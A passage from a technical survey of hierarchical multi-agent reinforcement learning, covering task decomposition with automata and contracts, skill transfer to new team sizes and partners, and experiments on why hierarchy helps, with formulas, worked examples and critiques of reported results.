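$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_i V_i - (N-1)\Big\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min_i V_i$$

If three agents each succeed 97% of the time, the team succeeds between 91% and 97% of the time. With ten agents, the lower bound drops to 70%.

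### Learning which split to use

Many splits can pass the test, and the best one depends on facts that the specification leaves out. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) describe three robots that have to repair two stations. Two of them, no matter which, must first meet at headquarters. The robots don't know about a hazardous area that can hold only one of them at a time. The best assignment of robots to tasks depends on this area and on which robots start near which station.

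LOTaD generates ten valid splits of the task, preferring those that give each agent few events and all agents similar numbers of them. At the start of every training episode, it picks one using the upper confidence bound, a multi-armed bandit rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried splits to an estimate of how well agents have recently done on each split's sub-tasks. All agents share one policy network, which takes the chosen split as an input, so learning to reach headquarters under a poor split also helps under a good one.

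LOTaD also drops the assumption that agents do not interfere with one another. A robot that finishes its repair inside the hazardous area and stops there has completed its own sub-task, but it blocks a teammate from entering. LOTaD therefore gives every agent the state of the whole task as well as that of its sub-task, and a small extra reward when the team finishes. Without the whole-task state, the robots mostly failed to complete the repairs.

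Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with two baselines that use the same reward machines. One gives every agent the whole task, and the other, ATAD, fixes the highest-scoring split before training. LOTaD did best in all five environments, although its learning curves show the best of its ten splits at each moment, which somewhat overstates its performance. LOTaD performed worse with very few splits, which may not include a good one, and with very many, which take time to try.

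A specification can also be a program. In Chang, Mu and colleagues' *E-MAPP* (2022), the designer writes a recipe for a cooking game with commands such as "chop the tomato", conditions such as "if there is a fire", and blocks marked as possibly parallel. One network checks whether the conditions hold. Others estimate whether an agent can complete a command alone, whether it can with help, and how long it will take. An allocator uses these estimates to choose the most efficient assignment. The team finished the hardest recipes 56.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for agents guided by ordinary sentences and 0% for MAPPO, which received no program. On easy recipes MAPPO finished 100% and E-MAPP 98%, so the program helped only when tasks were long. Marking the parallel blocks cut the average time from 20.3 to 17.6 steps.

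### From an arrow to a contract

An arrow in an automaton gives most of what a sub-MDP needs. Suppose an event x leads from state u to the next state. The goal set G(x) contains all situations in the environment in which x happens. The entry set I(u) contains every situation in which the team could be when the automaton arrives at u:

$$I(u) = \bigcup_{y \text{ leading to } u} G(y)$$

together with the starting situation if u is the initial state. If u follows "yellow button pressed", for example, the entry set contains the situations in which an agent is standing on the yellow button. The designer adds a time limit t and a required success probability p. A policy meets the requirement if

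$$\min_{s \in I(u)}\ \Pr\big(\text{reach } G(x) \text{ within } t \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s\big) \;\ge\; p$$

The minimum over entry states allows guarantees to combine. If five events have to happen one after another and each policy succeeds with a probability of at least 0.97 from every entry state, the team completes all five with a probability of at least

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.859$$

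To reach 0.95 overall, each policy needs about 0.99, since the fifth root of 0.95 is 0.990.

A sub-task policy's average success rate is not enough to predict how well it will work after another policy, because its success can depend on where it starts. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time from one corner and always succeeds from everywhere else, and 5% of its training episodes start in that corner. Its average success rate is 97%. If the policy before it also succeeds 97% of the time but always finishes in that corner, the two together succeed about 39% of the time, instead of the 94% that the averages suggest.

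*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) develops this scheme for a single agent. In one example, the agent must cross a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava, and arrive safely with a probability of at least 0.95. Each room is a sub-task with its own policy. A planner chooses a route and computes the success rate needed in each room along it. If training shows that the agent cannot cross a room reliably enough, the planner uses the measured rate to choose another route. Rooms that are on no planned route need no training.

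### One small automaton per event

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the scheme to teams whose members have different abilities. In its example, Chess-Maze, a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess and stand on coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Some gates open only when two plates are pressed at once. An automaton gives two alternative routes through the gates.

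On one of these routes, the yellow plate must be pressed twice. The knight presses it first, because only the knight can jump over the walls around it, and the rook presses it later while the knight holds the blue plate. In the method of Neary and colleagues, an agent's machine contains either every press of the yellow plate or none. Klukas and Neary number each press separately, so the rook can take the second without keeping track of the first.

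They then build a three-state automaton for each numbered event. The event is *armed* if the team may still need it later, *active* if it can happen now, and *resolved* if the team can no longer need it. For "king reaches the throne", the automaton is armed until the last gate opens, then active, then resolved. It needs as input only the events that change its state.

Klukas and Neary prove that these small automata always recombine into the team's automaton, so no test and no search over event sets are needed. The proof requires every state of the team's automaton to have a path to a single final state. The generator task as written does not meet this requirement, because its failure state has no path to any other state.

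Each event then gets a contract, under which the agent may assume that it starts in one of the entry states and that its teammates stay idle and out of the way. The agent must bring about the event within the time limit with the required probability. The contract does not name an agent, so the team can replace the knight with the rook for one event without changing the other policies.

#### Assigning events and setting targets

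IHA-MARL, the training method, has to find out which agent suits which event. Let σ_{i,x} be the current estimate of how often agent i succeeds at event x, z_{i,x} equal 1 if agent i gets that event and 0 otherwise, and p_x be the success rate that the contract requires. After each round of training, the algorithm chooses the assignments, the targets and the route through the automaton that minimise

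$$\sum_x \Big(p_x - \sum_i \sigma_{i,x}\, z_{i,x}\Big)$$

subject to the whole task reaching its required success level. This sum is the total improvement that the policies still need. If a route has five events with current rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.71 and the team needs 0.95, the cheapest solution is to raise only the weakest rate, to 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97, instead of raising all five to 0.99. Discounting in the full method changes the exact numbers.

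The algorithm then trains the policies that are furthest below their targets, measures them again and repeats the calculation. Once a policy has used up its training budget, the algorithm treats its success rate as fixed and has to compensate by using another agent or route.

In Chess-Maze, IHA-MARL first tried the upper route. After about 0.9 million training steps, the king pressed the first yellow plate 1% of the time and reached the throne 55% of the time, so the algorithm switched to the lower route. Three assignments there had success rates of zero at first. The algorithm reassigned the red plate and the first blue plate to the knight, which then succeeded at least 99% of the time at both. It also tried reversing the order of the last blue and yellow plates, but that failed, so it restored the original order. It then reassigned another plate to the rook, which left the knight free for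 the last blue one. After 2.75 million steps, every event on the route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%. The team then completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary recorded.

#### Results and limits

Klukas and Neary also compared IHA-MARL with LOTaD, ATAD and agents that all receive the whole task. They used two button games and a cooking game, with five training runs in each. IHA-MARL succeeded in 100% of the final test episodes in all three games, while the baselines' reliability varied from game to game. The baselines' training loops took roughly 7 to 11 times as long. In the cooking game, the median training loop took 132 seconds for IHA-MARL and between 1,369 and 1,447 seconds for the others.

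These times do not show that contracts make learning 7 to 11 times faster. IHA-MARL learned a table of values, whereas the baselines trained neural networks with PPO, which needs more computation per step. The timing tests used three runs each and stopped at a fixed step count, and the methods count steps differently. The tests did not measure how long each method takes to reach a given success rate.

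A table works in a small grid but not with camera images or continuous movement. IHA-MARL also carries out one event at a time while the other agents stand still, so its episodes were somewhat longer than the baselines' in some games, whereas LOTaD's robots can repair two stations at once. IHA-MARL's idle agents may hold down a plate but must not otherwise affect the working agent. The automaton ignores any event the algorithm did not order, so it would not register an agent that stepped on the wrong plate by accident.

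The success rates are estimates from 128 test episodes per policy. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) proposes using, turns the count of successes into a lower bound on the success rate. With 128 successes out of 128, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.89. An exact calculation gives 0.977, which is still below the 0.99 that a five-event task needs. Both figures also describe the average over the entry states in the test, whereas the guarantee concerns the worst one. Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are not certified.

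### Specifications that change after training

All these methods train for one task at a time. Guo, Işık and colleagues' *SpecMAGIC* (2026) instead applies fixed policies to specifications that are new at test time. The designer writes each specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. For example, "avoid magenta until you reach blue" is written ¬magenta U blue, where U means "until".

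An algorithm turns each agent's formula into an automaton and the automaton into sequences of reach-avoid sub-tasks. Each of these has a condition to reach, which moves the agent forward, and a condition to avoid, which would break the specification. Guo and colleagues add four operators for coordination:

| Operator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Req | B has to happen before A happens for the first time |
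| EachReq | B has to happen before every new occurrence of A |
| Sync | at least m agents meet a condition at the same step |
| Async | at least m agents meet it, possibly at different steps |

The negations of Sync and Async set upper limits, such as no more than one robot working on an object at a time.

#### Planning without the full automaton

A single automaton for the whole specification would have to contain every combination of the agents' progress. Guo and colleagues found that it averaged about 99 states for three agents and about 1,800 for five. With ten agents, the software had built more than 118,000 states when it reached a one-hour limit.

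SpecMAGIC uses a central planner that keeps a separate list of possible sub-task sequences for each agent and each coordination requirement, without ever building this automaton. The planner grows a tree of partial plans. In each iteration, it picks a partial plan at random, advances a random subset of the sequences by one sub-task and checks whether the new combination is compatible. Suppose robot 1 has to reach green, but only after robot 2 has reached blue. Until robot 2 reaches blue, the requirement adds "robot 1 in green" to the list of things to avoid. The planner rejects any combination that sends robot 1 to green at that stage and accepts one that sends robot 2 to blue first.

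Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns satisfies the specification if the robots carry it out, and that the chance of finding a plan, if one exists, approaches 1 as iterations increase. The planner looks for any valid plan and ignores distances. On average, it needed 65 iterations for three agents, 320 for five and 477 for ten, and the tree stayed at around a dozen nodes. Planning took 0.02, 0.17 and 8.6 seconds, respectively. The system plans again whenever an agent makes progress, so the delay would matter for a ten-robot team on a tight schedule.

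#### Why there is no team reward

Cooperative methods usually train with a team reward, but Guo and colleagues argue that this does not suit policies that must serve many specifications. For example, two robots might each have the sub-task of reaching their own region. One specification lets them arrive at any time, and another requires them to arrive together. The sub-tasks are identical under both, so a policy that receives only its sub-task cannot tell which behaviour the team reward favours.

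SpecMAGIC therefore rewards each robot only for its own sub-task and penalises it for collisions and for entering a region it should avoid. During training there is no planner, and every robot gets a random sub-task. The robots still share the arena, so they learn to avoid one another. At test time, the planner handles order and timing through the sub-tasks it assigns.

#### Results

Guo and colleagues tested three robots that sense coloured regions and one another by lidar, a laser distance sensor. They compared SpecMAGIC with ACC-MARL, an earlier method whose policies receive a learned summary of every agent's automaton. ACC-MARL cannot express the coordination requirements, so the comparison covers only individual tasks. Success means that the robots satisfied the entire specification:

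| Specification | Tasks like ACC-MARL's training tasks | Longer, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks, ACC-MARL | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Individual tasks, SpecMAGIC | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| With order requirements, SpecMAGIC | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| With count requirements, SpecMAGIC | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| With both, SpecMAGIC | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Longer individual tasks did SpecMAGIC no harm, but longer chains of order requirements did.

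The gap between SpecMAGIC and ACC-MARL depends heavily on the setting. ACC-MARL assumes that agents know the state of the environment, but lidar gives them only part of it. In ACC-MARL's own grid games, every agent has the full state. With two agents, the methods were level on the simplest tasks (0.86 each in one game), and ACC-MARL was slightly ahead on the longer version of those tasks in the same game (0.68 against 0.62). With four agents, SpecMAGIC was ahead throughout. In one game, it reached 0.55 against ACC-MARL's 0.28 on the longer tasks that also had regions to avoid.

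Guo and colleagues also trained policies with three, five and ten robots and tested each with all three team sizes. A policy's success rate stayed the same or improved slightly when the team was smaller than in training, but fell noticeably when the team was larger. With ten robots, a policy trained with five did better than one trained with three. The planner can handle ten agents, so the weak point is the lower-level policies, which were not trained in such crowded conditions.

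### What the specification costs

Somebody has to write the automaton, formula or program, and the tests described here check only whether the parts agree with it. If the designer of the generator task forgets the rule about the pipe, every split still passes its test, and every contract can hold even when the robots start the generator in a flooded room.

Language models can write a first draft of the sub-tasks. *RM-VLM* (2026) prompts a model to turn a plain task description into reward machines, with a separate machine for each independent sub-goal. It also prompts the model to supply logical preconditions that the description leaves out. The later steps cannot detect that a precondition is missing.

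Each event also needs a detector. In a grid game, a line of code can check whether an agent is standing on the yellow button. A real robot has to infer from its sensors that a door is open or a fire is out, and the automaton advances based on what the robot detects, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). Suppose a detector gives a false alarm once in a thousand steps and the robot spends 100 steps on the way to the event. The automaton then has a 9.5% chance of advancing too early, which alone exceeds the 5% failure rate that a target of 0.95 allows. E-MAPP learns its detectors from examples for which a simulator supplies the correct answers. Klukas and Neary, like Guo and colleagues, assume that the labelling function is known.

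## How well do learned skills transfer to new tasks and new teammates?

SpecMAGIC's robots carried out specifications they had not seen in training, but they did worse when the team was larger than in training. Papers use "generalisation" for both handling new tasks and working in larger teams, although a team can do one without the other. Suppose the four firefighters have learned to put out house fires and to carry people out of buildings.

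A hierarchy should help most when a new task combines known sub-tasks, as with a burning house with people inside, because only the upper level needs a new plan. The lower-level policies can stay unchanged, provided each sub-task ends in a situation from which the next policy can start.

If a team grows from four firefighters to eight but sub-teams still have two or three members, each lower-level policy faces much the same situations as before, and only the allocator has a larger problem. Crowding can disrupt this, as it did for SpecMAGIC, though it hardly affected the safety of HMM's agents.

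When no stored skill deals with a new sub-task, such as a chemical spill, a hierarchy can at best offer a good starting point for further training. Zhu and colleagues' skill graph does this for requests that are very different from the skills in its library.

When a volunteer from another town joins as a new partner, the firefighters' skills may still be useful, but the upper level has to infer what the volunteer is doing and choose a skill that fits.

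Changing only the layout, as when Iqbal and colleagues moved ALMA's enemy armies closer together, is a milder test than any of these.

### Skills from recordings of several battles

Much of the evidence comes from offline training, in which agents learn from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. They train on a few source tasks and are tested on others. Most papers take their tasks from SMAC. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) explains that the tasks in each set share the same unit types and differ only in the number of units. An "unseen task" in these papers therefore means a new team size, usually against a new number of enemies.

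A network must accept any number of units to transfer. The usual solution is a transformer that turns each visible unit into its own vector and can process a list of any length. Flat methods can use the same network, so this ability does not require a hierarchy.

#### Shared skills

ODIS, the method that Zhang et al. (2023) present in *Discovering Generalizable Multi-Agent Coordination Skills from Multi-Task Offline Data*, learns skills that all tasks share. In the first stage, an encoder reads the state and the whole team's recorded actions and gives each agent i a skill label z_i. A decoder then has to reproduce the agent's action a_i from the label and the agent's own history τ_i. Training maximises

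$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \ln p(a_i \mid \tau_i, z_i) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \,\|\, \text{uniform}\big)\Big]$$

where p is the decoder and q the encoder. If a label raises the decoder's probability for the recorded action from 0.3 to 0.9, the first term rises from −1.20 to −0.11. The second term limits how much information a label can carry, so that it describes a general behaviour rather than one exact action. The reward plays no part in this stage, and recordings from all source tasks go into the same set of labels. In the second stage, a QMIX-style network learns from the same recordings which label to choose.

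#### Shared and task-specific skills

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, argue that shared skills are not enough because the same manoeuvre needs different actions in different battles. In their method, HiSSD, each agent computes two skill vectors from its own observation at every step. The common skill c is for cooperation that works in any task, and the task-specific skill is for the details of the current task.

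The common skills of all agents together have to predict the next state of the whole battle. Training gives more weight to steps that went well, by maximising

$$\exp\!\big(A/\alpha\big)\,\ln f(s_{t+1} \mid c), \qquad A = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

where f is the predictor, V a learned value estimate and α a constant. With α = 1, a step that turned out 1 point better than expected counts about 7.4 times as much as one that turned out 1 point worse. The task-specific skill learns by comparison. Observations from two agents in the same task should give similar vectors, and observations from different tasks should give different ones. A lower-level network then imitates the recorded action, given the observation and both skills.

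Liu and colleagues trained on three SMAC battles between marines: 3 against 3, 5 against 6 and 9 against 10. They tested on nine others. With recordings from expert players, the win rates in the unseen battles were as follows. Behaviour cloning is a flat transformer that imitates the recordings, and the column shows the better of two versions:

| Unseen battle | Behaviour cloning | ODIS | HiSSD |
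|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| 10 against 10 | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| 12 against 12 | 71% | 59% | 76% |
| 7 against 8 | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| 8 against 9 | 16% | 20% | 47% |
| 10 against 11 | 45% | 42% | 86% |
| 10 against 12 | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 13 against 15 | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Average | 47% | 48% | 62% |

ODIS was hardly better than behaviour cloning here, and HiSSD's lead came mostly from battles where the team had one marine fewer than the enemy. Skills mattered more when the recordings came from a mediocre team. The averages were 26% for behaviour cloning, 35% for ODIS and 47% for HiSSD. With a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings they were 39%, 44% and 56%, and with recordings from the training of a mediocre team they were 41%, 42% and 48%.

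No method won more than 15% of battles against two extra enemies, and no source battle had a gap that large. It is unclear whether the skills failed to transfer or the battles were too hard, because Liu and colleagues did not report results for a team trained directly on them. HiSSD won only 66% of battles of 5 against 6, even though that was a source task. Liu and colleagues also report the best score for each task, which probably makes every method look better than it is, because nobody can pick the best policy for a new battle without trying it there.

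Removing the common skills cut HiSSD's average on the unseen battles to 46%, about the level of behaviour cloning. Removing only the prediction of the next state cut it to 55%. The task-specific skills were clearly distinct from one another in small battles, but those for 10 and 12 marines overlapped, so HiSSD seems to get worse at recognising new tasks as battles grow.

In a second test, six agents each controlled one joint of a simulated running robot, and each task disabled a different joint. This test comes closest to losing a teammate. When the disabled joint was one that had always worked in training, HiSSD scored 3,472 and 4,175 in two tests, against 3,218 and 3,931 for ODIS. But on the five source tasks, flat offline methods beat HiSSD three times.

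#### How much variety the recordings need

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few is More*, trained a flat offline method on battles with ten agents and found that it did poorly with fewer, although those battles look easier. ODIS, by contrast, failed to find useful skills when its only source task was small. Their method, SD-CQL, defines a skill by what it helps predict about the agent's own next observation, so the definition doesn't depend on the size of the battle. From recordings of three marines, SD-CQL learned to retreat when health is low and to attack otherwise, and twelve marines could use both skills. It was best on 10 of 14 task sets and within 4% of the best method on the rest.

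Flat methods also gain from varied data. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of different training tasks mattered more for zero-shot transfer than the amount of data. *MARL-GPT* (2026) reports that a single large model could handle bigger teams on SMACv2 if its training data included teams of similar size.

This kind of transfer can also work without offline data. Wang and colleagues trained RODE by trial and error on the corridor map, where 6 units fight 24. Without further training, it won half of its games with 18 units against 36. The team was three times as large, but it also faced two enemies per unit instead of four.

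### Skills for groups of agents

The skills in ODIS and HiSSD belong to single agents. If two firefighters regularly work together, one holding a ladder while the other climbs, it is more useful to learn a skill for the pair. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2024) presents VO-MASD, a method for finding such group skills in recordings. VO-MASD cuts each recording into five-step segments and turns each agent's segment into a vector. A grouping network divides the team into groups of any size. The method then replaces each group's vectors with the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of standard patterns, and a decoder tries to reproduce the recorded actions from that entry.

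Suppose the vectors for a pair are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). One entry in the codebook, "one holds, one climbs", is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another, "both climb", is (1, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances are 0.10 and 1.30, so the pair gets the first entry. The grouping network gets more reward when the decoder reproduces the agents' actions more accurately, so it learns to group agents only when that helps the decoder reproduce their actions.

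One version of the method stores a separate vector for each member of a group. Another, VO-MASD-Hier, has one codebook for groups and one for individuals. Neither separates shared from task-specific skills as HiSSD does. Both use the same fixed codebooks across tasks, and only the upper-level policy, which learns to choose skills with MAPPO, adapts to a new task. The skills transfer without retraining, but the team still has to train on the new task.

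The source tasks were battles of 3 against 3 and 5 against 5 marines, and the unseen tasks were 7 against 7 and 10 against 10. Chen and colleagues adapted ODIS to the same procedure and found that it learned worse than VO-MASD, especially on the unseen battles. In the 10-marine battle, most ODIS agents moved to a corner at the start, probably a habit from the smaller battles. Chen and colleagues report the win rates only as learning curves.

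Chen and colleagues included some recordings of their hardest "unseen" battle, MMM2, in the training data, because skills learned only from the easier battle MMM would fail there. These made up less than 5% of all the recordings. Replacing the 5-marine recordings with recordings of the 10-marine battle itself also gave much better results in that battle.

Skills sometimes transferred better when they were learned from weaker play. The version with a vector for each member did better in the 10-marine battle when it learned from a team that won about 60% of its source battles than when it learned from expert data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weaker team's games contained more patterns useful in the larger battle.

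In another test, the team earned a reward only for eliminating every enemy. MAPPO and QMIX never won in the 7-marine battle, the 10-marine battle or MMM2, while teams with VO-MASD's skills did. With these skills, the upper level doesn't need to discover basic tactics without any feedback. But the skills came from recordings of teams that already knew how to fight, while MAPPO and QMIX learned from scratch.

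### Sub-teams trained apart

In *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition*, Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2024) train agents in sub-teams first, as a football coach might drill attackers and defenders separately before a match. An expert divides the task, each sub-team trains on its own part, and the merged team then continues training on the full task, a stage called fine-tuning.

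Fosong and colleagues tested their method in three games. In Chainball, four players move a ball along a chain of 11 positions, and their combined choices set the probability that it moves towards the opponents' goal. In a version of Overcooked, two cooks on either side of a counter prepare and serve a tomato. The third game is a simulated football match. They trained four copies of each sub-team with independent PPO and merged them in all 16 pairings.

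The simple version gave mixed results. In football, it found a solution in far fewer steps than training from scratch, even counting the steps spent on drills. In Chainball, it beat every method trained from scratch but did not reach the maximum score. In Overcooked, it beat MAPPO and independent PPO, which learned nothing in any run, but QMIX trained from scratch did better.

#### Two ways to lose what the sub-teams learned

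Fosong and colleagues trace the Chainball result to miscoordinated exploration. Suppose two firefighters each earn 4 if both raise a heavy ladder, 3 if both use hoses and 0 if they choose differently. Early in fine-tuning, an exploring teammate raises the ladder only 40% of the time. Raising the ladder then earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average, while using the hose earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so both firefighters learn to use the hose. After that, neither can gain by switching alone, although both would earn more with the ladder.

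The merged Chainball teams sometimes got stuck on a combination of actions that wasn't the best. In the position closest to the opponents' goal, this was true of the team's most likely combination in 54% of 48 runs. In more than half of those runs, no single player could have improved it by changing only their own action.

The second problem is that agents forget their learned skills. In Overcooked, one cook has to pass the tomato across the counter before the other can chop it, but neither practised this handover in the drills. They earn no reward until they discover it, and in the meantime PPO's small bonus for varied behaviour gradually makes both policies random. Fosong and colleagues periodically tested the cooks on their original drills during fine-tuning and found that their scores fell.

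#### Protecting expertise

Their remedy, MEDoE, estimates how familiar each situation is to each agent. A classifier learns to tell observations from the agent's own drills from observations in the other sub-team's drills. Its output D is near 1 in familiar situations and near 0 in unfamiliar ones. During fine-tuning, D adjusts three settings:

$$T_i = T\,\beta_T^{\,1-D}, \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha\,\beta_\alpha^{\,1-D}, \qquad \kappa_i = \kappa\,\beta_\kappa^{\,D}$$

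T controls how randomly the agent acts, α is the bonus for varied behaviour, and κ is a penalty for moving away from the policy learned in the drills. The constants β are at least 1. If β_T is 4, T rises by a factor of 1.15 for a defender near their own goal, where D = 0.9, and by a factor of 3.5 for the same defender in attack, where D = 0.1. Agents therefore experiment more where they have something to learn, and their teammates can rely on them elsewhere.

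In Chainball and Overcooked, MEDoE solved the task in far fewer steps than any method trained from scratch and beat the simple merger. Adding only the penalty κ, at the same strength everywhere, also helped, but less. MEDoE did not improve football. Acting more randomly at every step made players jitter instead of running in a straight line, and a team could win if one player learned to dodge the opponents and score.

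All three games were fully observable, and an expert had to supply the sub-tasks. MEDoE also assumes that in most situations at least one agent has already learned what to do. This assumption is weakest for a handover that no drill contains, yet MEDoE's teams learned the handover.

### Partners the agent has never met

Fosong and colleagues can keep training the merged team until its members work well together, but a robot that joins a human crew for an afternoon cannot do this. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating on the fly with others, without prior coordination. The agent cannot train with its teammates or agree on roles beforehand, and it cannot change their policies. The agent and its teammates share a common objective, though some may also have their own goals.

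Teams that train together often do badly with strangers. Two firefighters who always practise together may settle on passing each other on the left in corridors, and each will collide with a volunteer who keeps right. Skills might help if the upper level can recognise the volunteer's habit and switch to a "pass on the right" skill. In Yang and colleagues' ball game, HSD won more often than QMIX when scripted players replaced two of its three agents.

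Two papers by the same researchers test this idea in Overcooked-AI, where two cooks make soup and earn 20 points per delivery. The learning agent trains with 16 partners of different styles and skill levels, then plays with 16 new ones. It has five or six skills and learns when to end each one. The hierarchy is inside this one agent, so there is no allocator.

#### Two rewards for partner-aware skills

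*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* presents PASD, which rewards a skill for producing similar situations with different partners and for differing from the other skills. A network turns each state into a vector. For a state s, let P be states from other stretches of play with the same skill, and N states from other skills. The reward is the average over P of

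$$\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s,s^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{s' \in P \cup N} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau}}$$

where s⁺ is a member of P, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and τ is a constant. Suppose P and N have one state each and τ is 0.5. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.83, and if they are equal, it is 0.5. This reward dominates early in training and then fades in favour of the score for soup.

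Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, compare actions instead of states. Their method, IAD, rewards the lower level for acting differently under each skill:

$$r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here π(·|s, z) gives the action probabilities under skill z, and π(·|s) is their average over all skills. If one of two equally likely skills goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time, each gets a reward of about 0.37. If they act alike, the reward is zero. The formula doesn't include the partner, so any adaptation has to come from practising with many partners and from the upper level's memory of how the current one behaves.

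#### Scores with AI partners and with people

The comparison methods were FCP, a flat agent that also trains with a pool of partners, and HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method that rewards its lower level only for the team's score. These are the average scores in five kitchens:

| Kitchen | FCP (flat), new AI partners | HiPT, new AI partners | PASD, new AI partners | IAD, new AI partners | HiPT, people | PASD, people |
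|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 138 | 118 | 166 | 173 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 91 | 86 | 146 | 141 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 84 | 96 | 101 | 115 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 51 | 38 | 57 | 60 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 37 | 36 | 47 | 44 | 20 | 35 |

PASD and IAD scored highest with new AI partners in every kitchen, and again with a model trained to imitate recorded human players. In Cramped Room, people delivered about six soups with PASD and four with HiPT.

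A hierarchy by itself did not improve play with new teammates. The flat FCP beat the hierarchical HiPT in four of the five kitchens with new AI partners and in all five with the imitation model. In the human study, people played only with hierarchical agents, so we cannot tell from it whether they would have done better with a flat one.

The human results also contain inconsistencies. The PASD paper reports a gain of 22% to 47% over HiPT, but its own averages give gains of about 30% to 75%. After rounding, the IAD paper's averages are identical to the PASD paper's for both methods in all five kitchens, although one study reports 19 valid participants and the other 24. The two papers therefore cannot count as independent evidence that partner-aware skills help people.

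### Where the evidence is thin

| Kind of generalisation | Without further training | With further training | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of known sub-tasks | SpecMAGIC: 83–96% success on longer, unseen specifications | Sub-teams trained apart: faster learning in football and, with MEDoE, Chainball | Experts wrote the sub-tasks or specifications; simulation only |
| New team sizes | Average over nine unseen battles, expert data: HiSSD 62%, ODIS 48%, flat imitation 47%; RODE: 50% on one larger map | VO-MASD: skills fixed, upper level retrained | Mostly one video game; at most 15% against two extra enemies |
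| New sub-tasks | No successful test | MEDoE: handovers in Overcooked; skill graph: wider spacing in flocking | Two small examples, both of which needed more practice |
| New partners | PASD and IAD: best scores in five kitchens; HSD: 52% of games with scripted teammates, QMIX 45% | Not tested | Mostly one two-player game; no human test against a flat agent; identical human averages in two papers |

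## Do the gains come from the hierarchy itself?

Most papers on two-level teams report that they outperform flat teams. The two teams usually differ in more than the number of levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the hierarchy. A second level also does not guarantee better play: in Overcooked, a flat agent outscored one of the hierarchical agents in most kitchens.

The two-level team often has more information than the flat team it is compared with. In the firefighting game, the allocator receives a list of fires, each building has its own reward, and a central controller observes the whole town every five steps, even after training. A team that sees only nearby flames and shares one reward would probably do worse whatever its structure. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues gave their skill graph a description of the task, while the competing MAPPO policy had to infer the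 task.

The two-level team may also explore better. A firefighter sent west for five steps covers more ground than one who picks a random direction at every step, but a flat method can also make agents keep moving in one direction. Tuning matters too, because researchers adjust their own method until it works and often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. The benchmark may also suit the method, as a game with two distant fires suits a method that divides the team by fire.

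### An experiment with one agent

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separated some of these explanations for a single agent. Its experiments used a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside to reach a target, or push a small block to a given place, with and without a maze. Within 10 million steps, hierarchical methods such as HIRO did well, while flat methods made almost no progress. HIRO's upper level set a new target position every ten steps.

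The robot observed the full state, so in principle a flat policy could match any hierarchical one. The hierarchy's lead therefore had to come from easier learning or better exploration. Learning might be easier because one decision covers ten steps, or because the value of a position is easier to predict than the value of a set of joint torques. Exploration might improve for the same reasons, since a robot that pursues each random position for ten steps travels further than one that applies random torques.

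Nachum and colleagues first varied the ten-step interval between goals separately for learning and for collecting experience. For learning, any interval longer than one step worked about as well as ten. For collecting experience, longer intervals helped in three of the four tasks, but a robot with a new goal at every step could still make progress where a flat robot made hardly any.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, using 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. If goals make learning easier, the shadow agent should lag behind HIRO even with good experience. It matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor, provided that its learning targets added up the rewards of several steps (three worked best). A flat agent with the same targets but without HIRO's experience still failed.

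The last experiment tried to get the exploration benefits of hierarchy using only flat policies. In one version, a flat policy learned the task while a second learned to reach random positions, and every few steps the second took over with a probability of 20%. In another, five flat policies all learned the task and took turns at random. Each version matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in their tasks came from better exploration. They also found that HIRO and the flat alternatives did worse when all the policies shared one network, so some separation between policies helped.

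These results cover hierarchies with fixed intervals and goals expressed as positions, which the researchers supplied. The flat version with random positions relied on the same knowledge. Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer to new tasks.

### What changes with a team

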